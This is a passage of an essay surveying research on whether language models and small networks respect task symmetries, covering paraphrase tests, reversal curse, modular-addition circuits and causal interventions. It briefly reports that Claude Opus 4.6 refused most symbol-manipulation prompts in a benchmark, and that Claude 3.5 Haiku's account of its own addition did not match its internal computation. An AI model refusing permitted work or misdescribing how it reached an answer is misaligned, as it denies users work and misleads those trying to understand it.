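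The theorems were all true, so a model that always answered "true" would have looked perfectly invariant. To rule this out, Thomas and Thomas made false versions of them with small changes, such as dropping a condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93 and 89 percent on an equal mix of true and false statements, where always answering "true" would have scored 50. A more serious limitation is that most of the models had to answer in at most 20 tokens, which left no room to reason. But DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, still changed its answer on 18 percent of the theorems it had initially got right.

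The paraphrases were often wrong. GPT-4o wrote them, and in one category 7 of the 15 that people checked had changed the meaning. For example, a number that divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o turned this into the claim that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part, which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. A model that switched its answer to "false" was therefore right. Thomas and Thomas found such errors by looking for paraphrases that most models failed after passing the original. When they applied the same check to an existing test, MathCheck, it flagged 4 of 129 paraphrases, and removing those moved GPT-4o from second place to last among four models.

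This is close to the procedure Nozick described for science, in which the results can correct the list of admissible transformations. But it would also flag a correct paraphrase that confuses most models, so a person still has to check each flagged paraphrase.

### Altered riddles as a test of excessive invariance

All these tests involve changes that shouldn't affect the answer. Fascendini and colleagues tested the opposite case by removing the trick from riddles, which should change the answer. The models responded to the change, but less than people did. The share of answers that gave a trick interpretation fell from 82.7 percent on the original riddles to 49.7 percent on the altered ones for models, and from 63.3 to 11.6 percent for people.

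Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 98 percent on the original riddles to 35 percent on the altered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 96 to 86 percent. Both had memorised the same share of the riddles, so a model that has memorised a riddle doesn't necessarily repeat its answer when the riddle is altered.

The comparison with people is uneven. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had memorised many of them. This probably explains part of people's disadvantage on the original riddles. People also had unlimited time, while the models had to answer without extended reasoning. Giving the original answer to an altered riddle isn't always a mistake. In one riddle, a prisoner who will be beheaded for telling the truth and hanged for lying can escape by saying "I will be hanged". In the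 altered version, the prisoner goes free for telling the truth, but the same statement still creates a paradox. Fascendini and colleagues accepted such answers as correct, so the models' scores already allow for them.

### Premise order

Some conclusions of the well-known early studies now need qualifying. In 2024, Chen and colleagues showed that language models reason less well when the premises of a problem are reordered. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), performance dropped by more than 30 percent when the premises didn't follow the order in which a solver would use them. One likely cause is that each position in a typical language model can draw only on the text before it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists both this and habits that models pick up from human writing as sources of order effects.

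Later results are more mixed. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that the order of logical conditions still significantly affected models trained to reason, but shuffling the conditions helped in one kind of problem. The original order had placed related conditions side by side, which may have led the models to commit too early to a wrong structure.

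### GSM-Symbolic

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic from 100 school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a template and changed its names and numbers to make 50 new versions. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all open. Only eight scored significantly differently on the new versions. These versions also contained larger numbers on average than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said otherwise. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats. The larger numbers accounted for half of the cases that remained significant.

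Changing a name in a problem and changing a number test different symmetries. The answer should stay the same when "Ali" becomes "Bo", but should change in a known way when 3 apples become 47. A model can reason correctly about the new number and still make an arithmetic mistake, so a score that combines both tests doesn't show which symmetry failed.

One set of harder problems in the original study added a clause that required another calculation, as *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) explains, so these problems were not rewritings. Another set added a clause that didn't affect the answer, which is a proper test of invariance, but Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release it, and later researchers had to make their own version. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied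 seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems and found that new formats and paraphrases largely didn't affect the stronger models. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, did far worse when the problems contained distracting information.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. The question in this test reverses a statement from the training text, so the test concerns how a model stores a fact, while the other tests concern how it reads a prompt.

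The name "reversal curse" can be misleading, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". Every cat is a mammal, but not every mammal is a cat. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore states the test in terms of a relation and its inverse. If Ali is Bo's teacher, then Bo is Ali's student. A model that concluded instead that Bo is Ali's teacher would have swapped the names without inverting the relation.

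Training a model to fill in words hidden throughout a text can reduce the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that this worked only when the model was trained to predict the first-named thing as well as the second. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions separately rather than as one fact. Such a model would correctly answer questions about facts it had practised in both directions, but it would have no general way to reverse a new one.

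### Stronger models and longer problems

The most direct test of a recent strong model closely resembles the height puzzles. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked the model whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. They then flipped some statements to the form "Bob is behind Amy", reshuffled them all, and gave the model this second version.

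Let R be the share of pairs where the model gets both versions right, D the share where it gets both wrong, and U the share where it gets only one right. Since the answers are yes or no,

accuracy = R + U/2, and invariance = R + D.

With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 73 percent, but it solved both wordings of the problem in only 56.8 percent of pairs. It solved one wording in 32.7 percent and neither in 10.5 percent.

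Measuring invariance also requires care, because two yes-or-no answers often match by chance. A model that answered "yes" at random 80 percent of the time would give matching answers on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of pairs. Jiang and Zhai corrected for this. The small model Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 75 percent of pairs with eight people, but averaged over all problem sizes, its agreement was no better than chance.

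GPT-5.4 answered both versions alike in 79 percent of pairs when it answered immediately and in 99.4 percent when it reasoned at length, averaged over lines of 4 to 1,024 people. When it reasoned at length, its accuracy was above 99 percent on both versions. With 2,048 people, however, it was right on 94 percent of the original versions but only 65 percent of the rewritten ones.

This failure may come from the difficulty of searching a very long text. Each person at an end of the line appears in only one statement, so a solver needs to find that statement but doesn't have to follow the whole chain. Length may not be the only cause, because Jiang and Zhai also wrote the 2,048-person problems somewhat differently from the shorter ones. Still, the rule is the same at every size, and a model that applied it without error would answer correctly however the statements were worded.

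Wording mattered much more than order in the shorter problems. Reshuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but fully rewriting them in the "behind" form lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by a further 9 and 11 points. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions from 93 to 71 percent. With this wording, it answered "yes" to 78 percent of the questions, though "yes" was correct for only half of them.

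Strong models also cope well with many changes to difficult mathematics problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On average, accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell further for open models, sometimes to zero. Some transformations made the text hard to read, for instance by running it up and down in columns, so a model could fail to decode a problem it would otherwise have solved. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, but it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and those refusals are weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

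A small pilot in *INDUCTION* (2026) tested models on 30 logic problems before and after renaming every symbol. Gemini 3 solved 12 of the originals and 10 of the renamed versions, while GPT-5.2 solved 20 and then 22. Neither result suggests a collapse in performance, but the totals don't show how many individual answers changed. GPT-5.2 could have switched between right and wrong on as few as two problems or as many as 18.

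Order can still matter a lot when a prompt contains many separate items. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) arranged items with different labels in deliberately uneven patterns, such as putting most of the majority label first or in the middle. Every model tested had a gap of at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst patterns, and for Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 26B the gap was around 90 points. These are worst cases, and a random order would usually do less harm. But they show that a model's success with reordered premises doesn't carry over to every task where order shouldn't matter.

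Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of failure that occur than of current limits. Better scores also wouldn't settle how a model reaches its answers. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes successful reasoning in which reordering the rules changes the model's internal representations but not its answer.

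### Broken symmetry as a reason not to answer

A failed symmetry test can be useful while a model is working, because it is a sign that the answer may not come from the information provided. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to decide when a model should decline to answer a question about supplied passages. The program replaces the names of people, places and organisations with invented ones, so that "Los Angeles" might become "Nova" throughout. It asks the question again, changes any invented name in the answer back to the real one, and compares the result with the original answer. It does this three times and gives the original answer only if at least two of the three results match it.

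For example, one model read in a passage that the footballer Gareth Bale spent much of his career as a winger, and had to answer what position he played in his final season. The passage doesn't contain the answer, but the model answered "winger" all five times, so repeated sampling gave no sign of a problem. When invented names replaced the real ones, the model answered "winger" once and replied twice that there was no information, so the program declined to answer.

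The names have to be invented because a model may have memorised facts about real ones. GPT-5.1's answers followed the invented names 80 percent of the time when the passages supported an answer and 22 percent of the time when they didn't. When the replacements were other real names, the figures were 69 and 48 percent, a much less useful difference.

On a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions, GPT-5.1 declined to answer 5 percent when simply asked and 70 percent with Nguyen and colleagues' method. A rival method, which judges whether the passages contain enough information, reached 71 percent. But on a test where nearly all the questions had answers, the rival method declined half of them, while Nguyen and colleagues' method declined only 0.5 percent. On 200 hard unanswerable questions, their method declined 71 percent and two rivals declined 9 and 11 percent. However, the researchers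 had selected those questions because both rivals' signals favoured answering, so the rivals were bound to do badly.

A model can give the same wrong answer after the names in a passage are changed, because it can misinterpret the passage the same way each time. An answer that changes with the names may still have been right originally. If someone asks who runs a well-known company and the passages don't include the answer, the model may still produce the right name from its training data. Declining to answer is correct if the task is to report what the passages establish, but unhelpful if the person just wants to know who runs the company.

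## Networks whose internal computation follows a task's symmetry

A model that gives the same answer to every version of a problem might still store each answer separately. To test whether its computation follows the task's symmetry, researchers have to look inside the network. This is easiest when the network is small and mathematicians know all the symmetries of its task, so most of this work uses arithmetic.

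### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. They then worked out from the network's parameters how it added the rest.

The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the angles of the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

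cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

This computation has the symmetries of addition. Moving k from b to a turns (a, b) into (a + k, b − k), which changes none of the scores because they depend only on the sum a + b. Adding k to a alone should raise the answer by k, and the old score of c does become the score of c + k. Inside the network, adding k to any number rotates its point by the angle wk. This rotation is the r(g) that the solution reading requires, and it is simple because, for a given k, the same matrix works for every input.

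With only one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the nearest wrong answer 0.998, leaving very little room for error. The network used five circles, with w equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113, and added up their scores. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles count equally, that wrong answer totals 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

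Nanda and colleagues found that this formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting the five frequencies left the network no better than chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved its performance.

The network soon got every training sum right, but it kept failing on other sums until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. They found that the circular mechanism, which follows the task's symmetry, grew steadily while accuracy on new sums was still low. Accuracy jumped only later, when weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removed the memorised answers.

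### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. The trigonometric identities require a network to multiply quantities from the two numbers, which a transformer's attention heads make possible. When the researchers made a small change to the design, replacing attention with a fixed average, the networks still added perfectly but used a different algorithm that did not add angles.

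Instead, these networks average the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by finding the line. The score for answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 12, with w = 2π/12, four pairs that all add up to 8 give these results:

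| Pair | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

The factor shrinks the scores of all twelve answers equally, so 8 still has the highest score for the first three pairs, though by a smaller margin each time. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the centre and every answer scores 0. The same happens for 2 and 8 and for 3 and 9, even though the three pairs have different sums.

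A single pizza circle therefore fails the equation in the solution reading for every choice of r(g). The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have the same internal representation, but adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second turns them into (2, 6) and (3, 7), which have different representations. Since r(g) acts only on the representation, it can't send one point to two different points. The pizza does respect some symmetries of addition exactly. Swapping the two numbers leaves its scores unchanged, and adding k to both shifts the scores by 2k, because neither change affects how far apart the numbers are.

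Using several circles makes up for the weakness of each. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers modulo 59 are exactly opposite on a circle. A pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined relied mainly on three circles, with w equal to 17, 3 and 44 times 2π/59. For two numbers that differ by 10, the factors on these circles are 0.93, 0.03 and 0.13, so the first circle contributes most of the score. The network got 33 percent of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91 percent with three.

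An even modulus is harder. Modulo 12, adding more pizza circles can't separate 8 from 2 as the answer to 1 + 7, because each one either gives the pair a factor of 0 or gives 8 and 2 the same score. Zhong and colleagues also found a second kind of circle, with the factor −cos(w(a − b)), which is 1 for this pair and so gives 8 a higher score than 2. For 4 + 4 the same factor is −1, which lowers the right answer's score, so such a circle needs less weight. With half the weight, the combined factors for the four pairs in the table are 0.5, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.5, and 8 gets the highest score every time. The modulo 59 network had circles of this kind too, but they barely affected its final answers.

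The pizza network satisfies the output reading, since it gets every sum right. It falls short on the solution reading because how far it scores the right answer above the others depends on the difference between the numbers, which is irrelevant to their sum.

Later work questions whether ordinary training ever produces a true clock. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks with hundreds of newly trained ones. In the first layer, both kinds of network arranged the inputs on the same disc and responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already argued that networks of different designs share one algorithm. The exception in the newer study was a simple network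 that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. It responded about equally to every pair, and so came closest to the full symmetry.

The earlier evidence for the clock is compatible with this, because a formula can fit a network well and still leave out something important. On each circle of Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75 percent of the variation in the scores, and the pizza formula explained 99 percent. The 95 percent that Nanda and colleagues reported still allows some dependence on a − b. These networks most likely respect the symmetry exactly in their answers and approximately in their scores.

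### Combining permutations

Modular addition is a special case of combining two members of a group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on several groups, including the 120 ways to shuffle five items. The order of two shuffles can change the result, so this task has less symmetry than addition, where a + b = b + a.

They proposed that the network represents each group member a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It multiplies the two matrices and gives each possible answer c the score

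tr ρ(abc⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case. Any group has a fixed list of basic matrix representations from which mathematicians can build all the others. In the network trained on shuffles, two of them accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the scores.

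Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design on the same task and came to a different conclusion. If one shuffle moves the item in place 1 to some place m, and the next moves the item in place m to place 5, together they move the item from place 1 to place 5. The paper reports neurons that detect such a match. In its worked example, one shuffle adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron's input, depending on m, and the other subtracts the number for its own m. The two contributions cancel exactly when the values of m agree. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together they identify any shuffle of five items. The 24 shuffles that move the item in place 1 to place 5 form a coset, and almost every neuron treated the members of some coset alike.

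Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both descriptions were true of single neurons, but that neither explained how the neurons work together. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified permute a small set of vectors. For shuffles of five items, there can be five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, which the matrices rearrange just as the shuffles rearrange the items. Each neuron handles one pair of these vectors. When a network has a neuron for every pair, the score for answer z to the problem of combining x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so

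score(gzh | gx, yh) = score(z | x, y)

for any further shuffles g and h. This is the counterpart of adding k to one of the numbers in a sum. Nothing in the design forced the networks to have this symmetry.

Wu and colleagues checked their explanation by using it to guarantee a network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, running this network on one problem establishes its accuracy on all 14,400. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the difference is too small to change which answer scores highest, the real network must be right.

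The researchers trained 100 networks on shuffles of five items. Tested on every problem, the networks averaged 100 percent accuracy. The program guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, and across all the networks it took about a third of the time needed to check every problem. A similar program based on cosets gave no guarantee. Another 45 networks departed from the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and others had neurons that didn't fit together as the symmetry requires. So even though the networks had the same design and training task and gave practically the same answers, only for some could anyone show that the computation followed the symmetry. The networks whose neurons didn't fit together also had larger parameters and a higher loss, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution.

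*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the basic representations a network uses depend on its random starting parameters, and that researchers find out which ones it uses only after training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified two-layer network, training almost always drives each neuron towards a single basic representation. The proof assumes that the network sees every possible problem during training, so it doesn't cover generalisation to new ones.

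Some tasks have symmetry only in parts. Modulo 6, multiplying by 2 is not reversible, since 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both give 2. But it is reversible within the pair {2, 4}, where 4 acts as the identity (4 × 2 = 2 and 4 × 4 = 4) and 2 is its own inverse (2 × 2 = 4). *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) examined transformers trained on modular multiplication of this kind. The networks appeared to divide the numbers into such families and use a method like Chughtai and colleagues' within each, which explained a substantial part of their scores but not all. This is encouraging for a defender of the definition because it suggests a network can use local symmetries where the whole task isn't a group.

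*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studied networks that combine a whole sequence of group members. The number of neurons a two-layer network needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Deeper networks can combine neighbouring members first and then combine the results, which works because the answer is the same however the sequence is bracketed.

### Carrying

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, and a network that adds written numbers has to carry. Dawes and colleagues asked which carrying rules a network can learn. A rule is a table that gives the digit to carry for each pair of digits. In base b, there are b^(b−2) tables that work for two-digit numbers, or 3 in base 3, 16 in base 4 and 125 in base 5.

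The simplest tables carry either nothing or one particular digit. In base 3, for instance, carrying 2 instead of 1 amounts to ordinary addition with the digits 1 and 2 swapped throughout. Rules like this work for numbers of any length. The other tables carry different digits in different cases, and some fail on longer numbers. Under one base-4 rule, adding 001, 002 and 003 gives 322 if one starts with the first two numbers, and 022 if one starts with the last two. A network trained only on two-digit sums could learn this rule without making any mistakes.

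Dawes and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on three-digit sums in bases 3 to 5 and tested them on six-digit sums. The networks learned the rules that always carry the same digit. They also learned a family of mixed rules with fairly simple tables, which remain valid for numbers of at least five digits. How easily a network learned a rule depended closely on the structure of the rule's table. The ordinary carrying table for longer numbers is close to a plain triangle, because a carry occurs whenever the total is large enough. The tables for the mixed rules have more jagged borders. With a suitable rule and input format, even these simple networks generalised far beyond the lengths they trained on.

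The input format explains much of the networks' success. The networks received the digits one column at a time, starting from the right, and applied the same connections to every column. This design already treated all columns alike, so the networks had to learn only how to add within a column and remember what to carry. Presenting each number in full, from left to right, makes the task far harder. The evidence comes from the networks' answers to longer sums, so it supports the solution reading less directly than an analysis of their parameters would.

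### Same or different

The task of deciding whether two things are the same has a very large symmetry group, because the answer doesn't depend on what the things are. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) represented objects as random lists of d numbers, trained small networks on a limited set of objects, and tested them on objects outside that set.

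They first built a solution by hand with four neurons. Let S(x) be the sum of the numbers in list x. The network computes

|S(x) + S(y)| − ρ|S(x) − S(y)|

and answers "same" if the result is positive. When x and y are identical, the second term is zero, so the answer is always right. When they differ, the answer is right with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50 percent for ρ = 1 and 94 percent for ρ = 10. This solution uses no information about particular objects.

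Whether training produced such a solution depended on a setting that controls how much the internal representations change. When the representations changed a lot, the connections from the two objects became almost equal or almost opposite, as in the solution built by hand. These networks needed few training objects, and their accuracy on new ones didn't depend on d. When the representations hardly changed, networks of the same design could still learn the task, but the number of training objects they needed could grow as fast as the square of d. Tong and Pehlevan call the first kind of behaviour conceptual and the second perceptual. Whether two lists match doesn't depend on their length, so the second kind of network was relying on irrelevant detail even when its answers were right.

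### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general training text, and researchers have described their methods in three ways. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic in several open models to a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each follow a narrow rule, such as responding when the answer lies in a certain range. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argued that the models add by a version of the clock algorithm. The same year, Anthropic traced the sum 36 + 59 in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to parallel paths. One path estimated the total, another used the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the one,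 which did not match the paths Anthropic had found.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 6 follows a narrow rule, but its response also repeats every 10 numbers, so it fits naturally on a circle of period 10. The remaining disagreement is about which description explains how the parts combine into an answer, and that may differ between models.

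The symmetry of addition helps to show what is general in such a mixture. If 10 moves from one number to the other, 36 + 59 becomes 46 + 49. The last digits are still 6 and 9, so the exact path does the same computation, and the rough total is unchanged. If 1 moves instead, the sum becomes 37 + 58. The exact path now uses the last digit of 7 + 8, which is a separate fact if the model stores these results in a table. The method would then respect the first symmetry because of its structure, but the second only because the table's entries happen to be correct. But the table needs just 100 entries, and they apply to numbers of any length. This is much better than memorising sums, though not as good as the circle found in networks that only add.

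All three studies examined answers that a model gives immediately, whereas a model that writes out its working can carry digit by digit. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue from a range of such findings that general mechanisms and crude rules of thumb coexist in the same model. If so, the solution reading can rarely lead to a single verdict on a whole model, or even on how it handles one task.

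### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never gave the model a picture of the board, but they could reconstruct the board from the model's internal activity. This required a second neural network, because a weighted sum of the activity didn't reliably show whether a square was black, white or empty.

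Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why in 2023. A weighted sum did work for predicting whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, because the model represented the board as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

This coding matches a symmetry of the rules. If every disc changes colour and the other player is to move, the same moves are legal. The "mine or yours" description of the board stays the same under this swap, so one rule for finding legal moves works for both players. With a black-and-white description, the model would need two rules, or an extra step that reverses the colours on every other turn.

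It would have been hard to discover this from the model's answers. Each move adds one disc, so unless a player has had to pass, the number of discs on the board determines whose turn it is. Swapping the colours keeps the number of discs the same but makes it the other player's turn, so no ordinary list of moves leads to the swapped position. The symmetry applies to the board position, which the model has to work out from the moves, and rewriting the input cannot test it.

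### Testing whether a network uses what it contains

Reading a board out of a network's activity shows only that the activity contains information about the board. To test whether the network uses that information, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also performed a causal intervention. They changed the activity so that a disc switched from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

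*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out the logic of such tests. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and says which parts of the network correspond to its steps. The network implements the algorithm if changing those parts always has the same effect as changing the corresponding steps. In the paper's example, the input is four digits, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree.

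The inputs 0010 and 1011 both give the output 0, because only the first pair matches in 0010 and only the last pair matches in 1011. To test the proposal, we can run the network on 0010 but give the neurons that supposedly hold the result of the first check the values they take on 1011. If the proposal is right, the network will behave as though neither pair matches, so the two checks will agree and the output should be 1. Neither input produces a 1 by itself, so this result would be hard to explain unless those neurons carried the outcome of the first check.

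The verdict depends on how one divides the system into parts. Geiger and colleagues describe the same circuit with different variables. One still holds the first check, but another holds the final answer, computed directly from all four digits, and the output copies it. In this description, changing the first check doesn't affect the output. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, and each can be translated into the other, so a researcher has to justify the choice of variables. If any translation is allowed, too many systems will count as implementing too many algorithms. The solution reading has a similar problem, since an unrestricted r(g) makes its condition almost trivial to satisfy.

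A successful intervention can also support a wrong explanation. Stander and colleagues tested their account of the shuffling networks with a series of interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. They concluded that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. They also concluded that a tight guarantee of accuracy is strong evidence for an explanation, though a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against it. These guarantees depend on a complete description of the network and the task, which nobody has for a large language model.

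Some interventions also push a network far outside its normal range. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed this pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can influence what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about the pattern's role at ordinary strength. Replacing values with those from another real input, as in the example with four digits, partly avoids this problem.

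### Imposing symmetry to find an algorithm

A symmetric computation can be hard to recognise if a network stores it in arbitrary coordinates. Lutz and colleagues dealt with this by forcing the symmetry on a transformer during training. In their classification task, each example in the prompt is a list of numerical features with a label, and the order of the features doesn't affect the correct label for the new case. At every layer, they shuffled the features and labels at random, applied attention, and undid the shuffle. Because the shuffle kept changing, the network couldn't adjust its parameters to suit it, as it could have with a fixed shuffle, and had to treat all features alike and all labels alike.

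The parameters of the unconstrained network showed little visible pattern. In the constrained network, they were regular enough to read as a short algorithm. Let X be the table of the examples' features and Y the table of their labels. Each layer calculates how strongly each example should attend to each of the others,

A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ),

and then updates both tables:

X → X + α′AX, Y → Y + γ′AY.

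XXᵀ measures how similar the examples' features are, YYᵀ measures how similar their labels are, and the softmax turns the result into weights that add up to 1 for each example. Training sets the numbers α, γ, α′ and γ′. Each example therefore moves towards the examples that resemble it, which separates the classes, and the examples near the new case provide evidence about its label. Lutz and colleagues then trained transformers on related tasks, including some with wrong or missing labels, and found the same pattern of parameters.

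The constrained network is evidence about the ordinary one only if the two work the same way. Averaged over five training runs, the two gave the correct label similar probabilities across 10,000 tasks, with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also responded similarly to small changes in the new case and relied on the same examples, which is better evidence than matching answers alone. But the shuffling networks agreed on almost every answer while differing internally, so similar behaviour does not prove that the unconstrained transformer runs this algorithm. To make the analysis possible, Lutz and colleagues also left out several standard parts of a transformer that full language models have.

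## Respecting symmetry without understanding

Several simple programs can respect a task's symmetries while plainly lacking understanding. If respecting symmetries is to be enough for understanding, the definition has to rule out each of these programs.

A program that prints "Dana" for every input is invariant under every change to the input. It even satisfies the solution reading's equation if its internal state never changes, because r(g) can then be the identity. But the program is right on only 288 of the 1,152 four-person height puzzles, so it fails the definition's requirement that the model "solves" the task.

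Averaging makes any program invariant, however bad it is. For example, a program might always give the first name in the text. There are 48 versions of the puzzle in which Dana is taller than Ali, Ali than Chen, and Chen than Bo. Dana and Bo each appear in one premise, so each comes first in 8 versions. Ali and Chen each appear in two premises, so each comes first in 16. Averaging over all 48 versions therefore produces a tie between Ali and Chen, whichever version the program is given. This makes the program wrong on every version, although it was right on 8 of them before averaging.

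Tahmasebi and Weber describe this kind of averaging as a projection. It removes the part of a model's scores that depends on the wording and leaves the rest unchanged, so it has no effect on a model that is already invariant. The remaining part can still be wrong, as the small models' bias towards reporting cycles in graphs showed.

Requiring correct answers excludes these cases but, applied strictly, the requirement also excludes some people who do understand. Suppose a student converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 30 instead of 32. Every answer is two degrees too low, yet raising the Celsius temperature by 5 raises the student's answer by 9, as it should. Most teachers would say that this student understands the conversion and has misremembered a number, and one correction would make every answer right. By contrast, the averaged first-name rule gives Dana and Bo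 the same score, so no later correction to its scores could separate the tallest person from the shortest.

### Keeping different problems apart

The averaged rule has discarded information that the task needs. One repair is to require a model to ignore all the changes that don't matter, and only those. The mathematical form of "all and only" is a maximal invariant, a function M for which

M(x) = M(x′) exactly when x′ = g·x for some g in G.

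In other words, M takes the same value on two inputs exactly when they are in the same orbit. Reordering and flipping divide the 1,152 puzzles into 24 orbits of 48, one for each ordering of the four people, so the ordering is a maximal invariant. The averaged scores are invariant but not maximal, because they depend only on which two people are at the ends and so have six possible values.

A maximal invariant contains everything that an invariant answer can depend on. If M(x) = M(x′), then x and x′ are rewritings of each other, so any invariant f gives them the same answer. Someone who knows the ordering can therefore say who is tallest, who is third, or how many people are shorter than Ali.

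It would be a mistake to require a model's answers to be a maximal invariant. "Who is the tallest?" has four possible answers and the puzzles have 24 orderings, so each correct answer covers six of them. A yes-or-no question merges even more orderings. Internal states have no such limit, so a defender can still ask for a maximal invariant inside the model.

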